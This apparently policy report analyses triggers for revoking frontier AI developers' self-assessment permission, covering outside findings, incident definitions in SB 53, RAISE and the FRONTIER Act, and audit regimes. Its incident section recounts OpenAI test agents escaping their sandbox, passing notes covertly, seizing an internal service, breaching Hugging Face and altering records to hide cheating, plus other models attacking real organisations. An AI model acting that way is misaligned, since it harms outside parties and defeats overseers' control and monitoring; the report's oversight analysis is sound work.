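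The results also depend on the share of assessments that are unsound. If it is only 5 percent, the chance falls to 21 percent under the broad trigger and 51 percent under the narrow one. A regulator cannot measure this share directly and would have to estimate it from audits or independent retesting.

Findings about popular models are also harder to interpret because more people test those models. Suppose outsiders test one model so thoroughly that they would find a new capability or safeguard failure 80 percent of the time if the developer's assessment were unsound and 30 percent of the time if it were sound. If 20 percent of assessments are unsound, as before, a finding would mean only a 40 percent chance that this one is unsound. A rule that only counted findings would treat the most closely studied developer as the least reliable. A lack of findings is weak evidence that an obscure model's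 assessment is sound. Under the table's broad trigger, it lowers the chance that an assessment is unsound only from 20 to 12 percent.

A law could reasonably count repeated modest findings as well as single severe ones. Under the broad trigger, if a developer's assessments are either all sound or all unsound, the chance that they are unsound rises from 56 percent after one outside finding to 86 percent after independent findings about two of its models. That is slightly higher than the chance after one severe finding under the narrow trigger.

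### What a usable trigger has to specify

A legislature could make the narrow trigger precise with a clause like this invented one:

The regulator must act if, within 12 months of a model's release, a government laboratory confirms a capability or a way past a safeguard that the developer's filed assessment ruled out. This duty applies only if the laboratory used no more computation, attempts or expert time than the developer claimed the assessment covered, and the result gives an attacker significant help that no other developer's model could have given on the release date.

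The clause needs to require the developer to file specific claims before release, such as "novices using this model cannot complete the following steps" or "no bypass that takes an expert less than 200 hours to find will unlock these behaviours". Otherwise, people will argue afterwards about what the developer meant. A developer that could not support such a claim would have to say so, and the regulator could then require stronger safeguards or an outside test.

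The *elicitation budget* determines whether a later success contradicts the developer's claim. If a developer tested with 10 million tokens per attempt and outsiders succeed with 8 million, its assessment has a problem. If they needed 60 million, the developer may have reported its results accurately, though its budget may have been too small. For safeguards, the budget might be hours of expert effort. Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing before it released Fable 5, yet Jassy was describing Amazon's bypass to officials two days after the release. Either the testers had missed something fairly easy to find, or they had seen similar bypasses and considered them harmless. Their records could show which.

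Developers could protect themselves by claiming very little, so the regulator would have to set a minimum testing budget based on attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that already bases its elicitation effort on the resources of the attackers in its threat models, but finds that the framework could describe those resources in more detail. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, which would make it harder for developers to rely on small ones. If a model is still improving at the largest budget, the regulator should not accept a claim that it lacks the ability.

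The *time window* matters because people keep building better tools for existing models. If researchers get a dangerous result two years after release, using software that did not exist when the developer ran its tests, the result reflects the new software more than the quality of those tests. The window has to be long enough for outsiders to examine the model, and 12 months is only a guess. A later finding may still justify restricting the model. It may also show that the developer failed to update its assessment, which a separate duty could cover.

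A *severity* requirement keeps trivial flaws from counting. For cybersecurity, the clause could replace "significant help" with a level on a scale like Anthropic's, adjusted to measure the quality of the assessment. For biology, the regulator might measure how many more novices complete a simulated task with the model than without it. The legislature or regulator would still have to choose how much extra risk is acceptable, but could do so in advance for every developer.

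The *comparison with other models* excludes results that attackers could already get elsewhere. The invented clause uses other developers' models for this comparison because a company should not be able to excuse one bad assessment by pointing to an earlier model of its own that it also misjudged. But if several developers release equally dangerous models, each can cite the others and none will set off the trigger. A regulator could limit the comparison to models that an independent assessor has judged acceptable, though few such models may exist at present.

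Under this clause, Amazon's finding would probably not have counted against Anthropic if Anthropic's later tests were accurate, because they showed that at least two other developers' models could do the same. A government laboratory could have checked this by running those models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Testing whether the bypass could enable anything worse would have taken longer, and the regulator would have had to decide in advance who would bear the risk during that time.

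## Serious incidents

Post-release findings usually come from deliberate testing, but incidents happen whether or not anyone is testing the model. Some make headlines, so a legislature drafting a list of triggers will probably think of them first. To revoke a developer's permission because of an incident, a regulator has to know that it happened, decide whether it meets the legal definition, and work out what it implies about the developer's assessments, all of which proved difficult in the summer of 2026.

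### What counts as an incident

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception is the only type of incident that can count before anyone has suffered harm. It counts if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit deception.

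Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition, including the deception clause. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report, starting when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts this trigger with California's, where the duty begins only once an incident has definitely taken place.

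Anthropic's June 2026 framework treats the theft of model weights as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, but it treats loss of control as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires injury in neither case. Developers would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it had occurred, but the bill does not define "control".

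The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report these incidents without undue delay. Signatories to the Code of Practice have two days to report disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms.

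### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. To see their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks inside isolated environments called sandboxes. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere.

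The trouble had begun two months earlier, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On May 8, during training, an agent that could not access some files it needed tried to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. Within days, agents were using the service to leave one another notes. By May 26 some had reached the internet through it, which was forbidden, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the access.

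On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The service crashed on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and on July 8 agents reached the internet again. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local, citing a review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

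Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). It announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find until July 20, after an alarm about other agent activity in its own network, that its agents had collected some of the same credentials that Hugging Face had lost. It disclosed the incident a day later and said that the models had been trying to cheat on the test (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

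OpenAI concedes in its August report that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

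The outside review could not establish whether OpenAI had responded well. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

### The official response

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Alabama also subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

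California sued OpenAI on November 16. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the case relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and that Attorney General Bonta wants a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of every case. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has been transparent about its own.

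### One incident under five definitions

| Rules | When loss of control counts | Time to report | Does the Hugging Face incident count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | If it causes death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | No, according to the state |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | If it causes death or bodily injury | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Probably not |
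| **Anthropic's framework** (proposal) | If it causes death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery or reasonable belief | Probably not |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | Always | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Yes |
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | If it leads to one of the listed harms | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably |

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, lists autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. But the attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than the law requires for a catastrophe.

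The deception clause is the only part of the first three definitions that might apply. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking, although KQED and Mission Local both describe the law as excluding incidents that happen during evaluations. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating, but that these attempts were aimed mostly at automated graders and never changed the logs that its monitors read. A trigger based on this clause would not be objective, because one lawyer could call this deception intended to subvert the developer's monitoring and another could reply that it fooled nobody and did not show a greater risk of mass deaths.

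The FRONTIER Act's definition clearly covers the attack, but it doesn't settle when OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control. If unauthorised internet access counts as a loss of control, the deadline would have been around May 29. If control of a shared internal service counts, it would have been July 8. If agents have to attack another party's systems, OpenAI would have had until July 23, three days after it made the connection.

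The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, but an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident anyway, and its publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, though with reduced safeguards. A permission to self-assess that covered only release decisions would have the same gap, because revoking it would not affect how a developer tests models it does not release.

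### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test sessions, 141,006 of them according to CTV News. On July 30, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. In the most serious case, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a model that was struggling to reach a fictional company attacked a real one with the same name. It extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

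On August 5, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also hacked an outside organisation during a test. Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta with concerns about the company's containment and how it authorises weaker guardrails for testing. Irregular, the testing contractor, said the model had not escaped from a sandbox and the cause was the same test environment fault that Anthropic had already disclosed (The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026)).

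Anthropic's and Meta's models had instructions to attack a target and attacked the wrong one, so it is debatable whether the developers lost control of them. Responsibility is also hard to assign. A contractor's environment was at fault, but both developers had relied on it, and Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely depended on a single layer of defence. If a regulator revoked a developer's permission and required outside testing instead, the developer's models could end up being tested by the same contractor.

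### What an incident shows about the developer's judgement

Sometimes an incident is an outcome that the assessment had allowed for. A developer might estimate that each test of a certain kind has a 1 percent chance of letting an agent reach the internet. It should then expect about one escape in 100 tests, so one escape would be no reason to doubt the estimate. Eight escapes would be a strong reason to doubt it, because the chance of eight or more would be less than one in 100,000 if the estimate were right. A regulator that considers even a 1 percent risk too high should restrict the tests rather than revoke the developer's permission to self-assess.

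An incident is stronger evidence against a developer's assessment if the developer had judged it implausible. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an escape at one in 1,000. The regulator is 90 percent confident in this figure but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the true risk is one in ten. After a single escape, the regulator's confidence in the developer's figure should fall to about 8 percent. The regulator can make this calculation only if the developer committed to a figure in advance.

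OpenAI could not easily have argued that every expert would have made the same mistake. KQED reports that in April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and the model succeeded, then reached the wider internet on its own.

A developer's failure to act on a warning is the best reason to stop relying on its risk assessments, because it shows how the company responds to evidence that it may be wrong. A company that neglects warnings about hacking may well neglect warnings about biological weapons too, especially if the same managers decide how to respond to both.

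On June 27, OpenAI's responders had worked out what the agents were doing and still let the run continue, which is worse than missing an alarm. They responded much more firmly on July 5. But when testing resumed two days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, which another team had seen in May. OpenAI's decision that it was safe to continue therefore did not draw on everything its staff had learned.

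Hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was. Security teams investigate many alarms that turn out to be harmless, so a regulator would need OpenAI's records to find out how often its staff had seen similar activity and what they had done about it. If they had correctly dismissed hundreds of such alarms, the mistake on June 27 would be easier to excuse.

### Incidents grow with use

A developer that runs ten times as many tests as an equally careful rival will have about ten times as many incidents. A rule that revoked permission after three incidents in a year would therefore penalise developers for testing more.

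Incident rates are a fairer way to compare developers than incident counts. A developer with ten incidents in a million test sessions has more incidents than one with a single incident in 20,000 sessions, but only a fifth of the rate. However, a developer could lower its rate by running many easy tests, and could lower both its rate and its count by searching less thoroughly for incidents. Anthropic gave the number of sessions it had searched. The introduction to California's complaint says that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times but does not say how many tests OpenAI ran, so the figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's.

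The objection is weaker when the trigger is a warning the developer didn't act on. More testing will produce more warnings, but a developer that expands its testing can also hire more people to respond to them.

### Waiting for harm

If the trigger were an incident as California defines it, a regulator would usually have to wait until someone had died or been injured.

Another option is to act on near misses. The aviation industry learned their value from a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

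A near miss often has no victim to report it. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its systems, but outsiders were unlikely to discover what the agents had been doing inside OpenAI's network in June. A regulator therefore has to rely more on what developers tell it if it wants to act earlier.

### Would developers still report?

Developers may stop looking for incidents if they automatically lose their permission for reporting one. Under a rule that revoked permission after any loss of control, Anthropic would have lost its permission if its search through 141,006 test sessions had found one.

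US aviation offers pilots protection in exchange for reports. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

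The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Protection for reporters probably contributed to the increase, but air traffic also grew, filing became easier, and airlines began passing on reports from their own programmes.

A 2001 Danish law protected aviation staff from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, kept their reports confidential and made it an offence not to report. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, wrote in 2003 that reports from controllers rose from 15 the year before the change to 980 the year after. An increase in air traffic could not explain a 65-fold rise. But the law introduced all three measures together, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed. The figures also don't measure how much safer flying became.

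Removing names would do little to protect AI developers, because there are so few that the details of an incident would often reveal which one had reported it. The FAA's programme for companies is a closer parallel. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses a violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause.

Protection for companies that report problems works only if the regulator checks that they have stopped the dangerous activity. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that 46 of its aircraft had missed inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying them, and it operated another 1,451 flights with these aircraft before finishing the inspections. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, after two of its own inspectors had taken their concerns to Congress.

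A pilot who reports an honest mistake can avoid punishment, but the FAA can still act if the mistake reveals a lack of qualification or competence. Revoking a developer's permission to self-assess is a similar judgement about competence. Aviation's experience is a good argument against revoking permission automatically after every reported incident, but it does not support ignoring what a report reveals about the developer.

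### Triggering on late or concealed reports

A legislature could instead make revocation automatic when a developer conceals an incident. Let *r* be the cost to the developer of reporting on time, *d* the chance that a concealed incident will be discovered, and *C* the developer's loss if it is. If the developer considers only money, it will report when *r* < *d* × *C*.

Suppose revocation costs the developer $200 million, as in the earlier examples. If every incident leads to revocation, *r* and *C* are both $200 million, and the developer does better to conceal an incident unless it is certain to be discovered. If a timely report leads only to a review that costs $10 million, the developer does better to report whenever the chance of discovery is above 5 percent.

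The chance that a concealed incident will be discovered therefore still matters, though it need not be high. Victims, employees and journalists can expose an incident. Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. Requiring the Under Secretary to review public reports too would make concealment riskier.

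Lateness is more objective than most triggers, but someone has to decide when the developer learned of the incident. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff understood much that the company's incident-response leaders still did not know in early July. If the legal deadline depended only on what leaders knew, a developer would benefit from keeping them uninformed. The deadline should run from when anyone responsible for safety or security has the relevant facts, and developers should have to keep dated records of alarms and how staff decided to respond. A report that is a day late because of an honest mistake might deserve a fine, while deliberate concealment would justify revocation.

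A developer could still report every incident promptly and fix nothing. Each report of a loss of control should therefore lead to a review of what warnings the developer had and what it did about them. Current law does not require the reports to include this information. Reports in New York must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event counts as an incident and whether it involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more information by regulation. If the review found that responsible staff had recognised a loss of control and let the activity continue, the law could presume that the developer should lose its permission unless it showed that the decision was reasonable at the time.

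If such rules had been in force in July, and the takeover of OpenAI's internal service had qualified as a loss of control under them, the regulator would have received a report by July 8. It would then have had three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face to ask why testing had resumed.

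## Audit findings

Properly reviewing a loss of control requires reading the developer's records. An auditor can read them before anything goes wrong, without waiting for the developer to report an incident. A law could let an auditor's finding decide whether a developer keeps its permission to self-assess. This would be sensible only if the finding is reliable and the auditor has no strong reason to soften it.

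### Following the framework, and having a good one

A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. An *adequacy assessment* evaluates whether the framework and the developer's actions under it keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both from the largest developers.

Section 4(c) covers compliance. Each year, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including how much power the responsible senior staff have. Section 5 covers adequacy and applies only to the largest developers. A licensed verifier would judge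 their frameworks, governance, monitoring and mitigation for both internal use and released models. The verifier would have to report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" and recommend corrections.

Illinois requires only a compliance audit, but its scope is wider than section 4(c)'s. Under the Illinois General Assembly's final text, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, state officials have a right only to a redacted copy of the report. A redacted copy may be enough for a fine, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But a regulator deciding whether to trust the developer's next assessment would need to see the evidence behind the finding.

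Compliance findings are more objective than judgments about whether a framework is adequate. If a developer's framework commits it to 200 hours of expert testing before each release and it logs only 140, any two auditors would agree that it broke its commitment. They might disagree about whether 200 hours would have been enough. That question is more relevant, because a developer can follow a useless framework perfectly. Compliance findings are still evidence of a developer's reliability, since a company that ignores its own rules may also ignore its own test results.

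Companies can also audit themselves through an internal team that reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that internal or external assurance yet covered compliance with safety frameworks. They expect findings about governance to stay accurate longer than findings about a model, which can soon become outdated as people find new ways around the model's safeguards. An internal team could warn the board early, but a regulator could not treat its approval as independent.

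The FRONTIER Act says little about what happens if a verifier finds a developer's response to an audit inadequate. Bullock complained that under an earlier draft, a developer could hire an auditor, give it access and then do nothing meaningful about its recommendations. The introduced bill gives the developer 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the findings. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is adequate, and the government receives the exchange within 30 days of the original report. The bill penalises a developer for failing to respond or for misrepresenting its response, but lists no penalty for failing to carry out the repairs. The government could try to close this gap by regulation. Losing permission to self-assess would be a natural consequence, more serious than a fine but less drastic than an emergency order against a model.

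### How much an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit. Its cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Testing through an outside connection found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
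| **2. Moderate** | Several months; $1 million or more | The company's own capability tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure. | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| **3. High** | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size. | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools |
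| **4. Very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even if it was trying hard to cheat. | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes the top two levels as infeasible for now.

A low level of assurance weakens a clean report more than an adverse one. An auditor who spends three weeks with a model and finds nothing has shown little, because shallow audits will miss many faults. But if the same auditor finds that the developer never ran a test it reported, the short visit does not make that finding less true. A regulator can therefore act on the faults a shallow audit finds, provided the developer has had a chance to supply evidence the auditor overlooked.

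*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to staff, incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions and models without safeguards. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as financial auditors do. Before the report is final, the company could correct factual errors, and its objections would be recorded. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. The conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them change, for instance when the company modifies the model.

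*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting evaluators inside the company, with access like that of employees who do similar work. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. The later METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI lasted six days on site. Its investigators could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

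Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Each report would list earlier recommendations that the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would have to give reasons for refusing any request for information and publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board and, as the system matures, to a government body. From these dated records, a regulator could tell how long a developer had known about a weakness, which an annual audit might not capture.

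Both leading American developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. No law requires these arrangements, so either company could end them.

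### What outside reviewers have found

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which show what adverse findings look like in practice. The earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), accepted the company's conclusion that the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places.

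A sharper disagreement followed over Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40 percent.

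Five employees initially either gave a higher answer or did not answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their views, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR expected the company to correct this and dropped the point from an updated version of its review.

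METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) graded each problem by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue added meaningful uncertainty, and a critical issue would probably lead METR to disagree. The review found several significant issues but no critical ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

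A regulator deciding on revocation should give more weight to the inadequate evidence than to the correct conclusion. A survey that could not distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 40 percent chance would have looked equally reassuring if the model had been more dangerous. METR's "critical" grade would make a poor trigger because it depends partly on what the reviewer knows from other sources. A better grade would measure how likely the developer's method was to reveal a serious risk if one existed.

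The most recent dispute concerns the numerical threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI dramatically accelerating AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

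METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

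It can be hard to determine whether a developer has crossed a threshold in its own policy. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to combine the evidence. If failing to declare that it had reached the threshold had been legal grounds for revoking Anthropic's permission, the outcome would have depended on which indicator the auditor preferred. Anthropic could reduce the ambiguity by naming the indicator in advance and requiring extra precautions from, say, 1.7.

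The public cannot settle the argument either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would let the government see the full assessment and supporting material on request.

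Anthropic also had the right to veto some of these reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers' conclusions did not change. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a law could not rely on findings that a less cooperative developer could suppress.

### A scale of findings

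A regulator could use five grades of finding, each with its own consequence. The examples are invented.

| Finding | Example | Effect on permission to self-assess |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor deviation** | The developer publishes a test summary four days late. | None. The auditor checks next time that it has corrected the problem. |
| **Material weakness** | Its biology tests use too small a computing budget to reveal what its newest model can do. | A repair period begins. Until it ends, the developer needs an outside biology test before each release. |
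| **Repeated, unremedied weakness** | The deadline passes, and the next audit finds the same small budget. | Automatic revocation, limited to biology if the other tests are sound. |
| **Refused access** | The developer withholds test logs after an independent referee has ordered it to hand them over. | Automatic suspension until the auditor has the logs. |
| **False statement** | It reports the results of a test that its staff never ran. | Presumed revocation, unless the developer shows that it made an honest and reasonable mistake. |

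The FRONTIER Act uses the term "material weakness" without defining it. In financial auditing, it means a defect in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in its accounts will go undetected. For AI, it could mean a defect that leaves a reasonable possibility that the developer's assessment will miss a catastrophic risk. Auditors would often disagree about what counts, so a first finding of material weakness should open a repair period, during which the developer can contest the finding, rather than end the permission automatically.

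Automatic revocation is much easier to defend once the repair deadline has passed, because the difficult judgement has already been made and the only remaining question is whether the developer made the required repair. For this to work, the original finding must define precisely what would count as a repair. "Rerun the biology tests with at least 50 million tokens per attempt" is easy to check, while "improve elicitation" would reopen the original argument. A regulator would also need discretion to act against a developer that repairs each weakness on time but has a new one at every audit.

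Refusing access can also justify automatic suspension, because the developer can end the suspension by handing over the material, which limits the harm if the suspension was a mistake. Developers will sometimes have good reasons to restrict access, and the FRONTIER Act would let them impose reasonable security rules on verifiers. An independent referee could decide within a few days whether restricted access, such as viewing logs in a locked room, is enough. Without an automatic consequence, a developer with something serious to hide could refuse access and accept a fine.

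A false statement is potentially the most damaging finding, but it is less suited to automatic revocation. Anthropic's claim about its survey was inaccurate, and METR learned this from information the company had provided. A rule that revoked permission for any inaccuracy would have punished Anthropic for one misreported answer out of 16, and other developers would have learned to share less with reviewers. An honest error that reveals poor methods can still count as a material weakness. If evidence shows that managers knew a statement was false, no repair period would be appropriate, because every later assessment depends on their honesty.

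### Would the auditor soften the finding?

The main objection to relying on audits is that the developer usually pays for them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about how independent AI evaluators are. A harsh automatic consequence for adverse findings could make the problem worse.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $5 million from a developer over the next few years. If a finding would revoke the developer's permission, reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of $2.5 million. Softening the finding carries a 20 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $10 million, an expected loss of $2 million. An auditor that cares only about money will soften it. If the same finding instead opened a repair period and raised the chance of losing the client by 20 points, reporting it would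 cost an expected $1 million, and the auditor would report it.

Financial auditors face a similar choice when they doubt that a client can stay in business for another year. They must then say so in a *going-concern opinion*, which may frighten the client's lenders. Some loan agreements treat the opinion as a default. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013), a research review, found that 40 to 50 percent of American public companies that went bankrupt had received no such opinion beforehand. Of the companies that did receive one, 80 to 90 percent did not fail in the following year.

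Some companies collapse unexpectedly, so the missed bankruptcies do not prove that auditors hid their doubts. The large number of warnings to companies that survived suggests that auditors often do speak up, but they do so knowing that a warning does not automatically close the company. If every going-concern opinion had done so, the opinions would have shut four to nine businesses that would have survived the year for each one that would have failed. Auditors would probably have written far fewer such opinions.

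Auditors might also withhold a warning for fear of causing the failure they predict. Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction versus Inducement*, estimated that a going-concern opinion raises the chance of bankruptcy by less than one percentage point. The fear is therefore mostly exaggerated in financial auditing, but it would be justified for an AI auditor whose finding automatically revoked a developer's permission.

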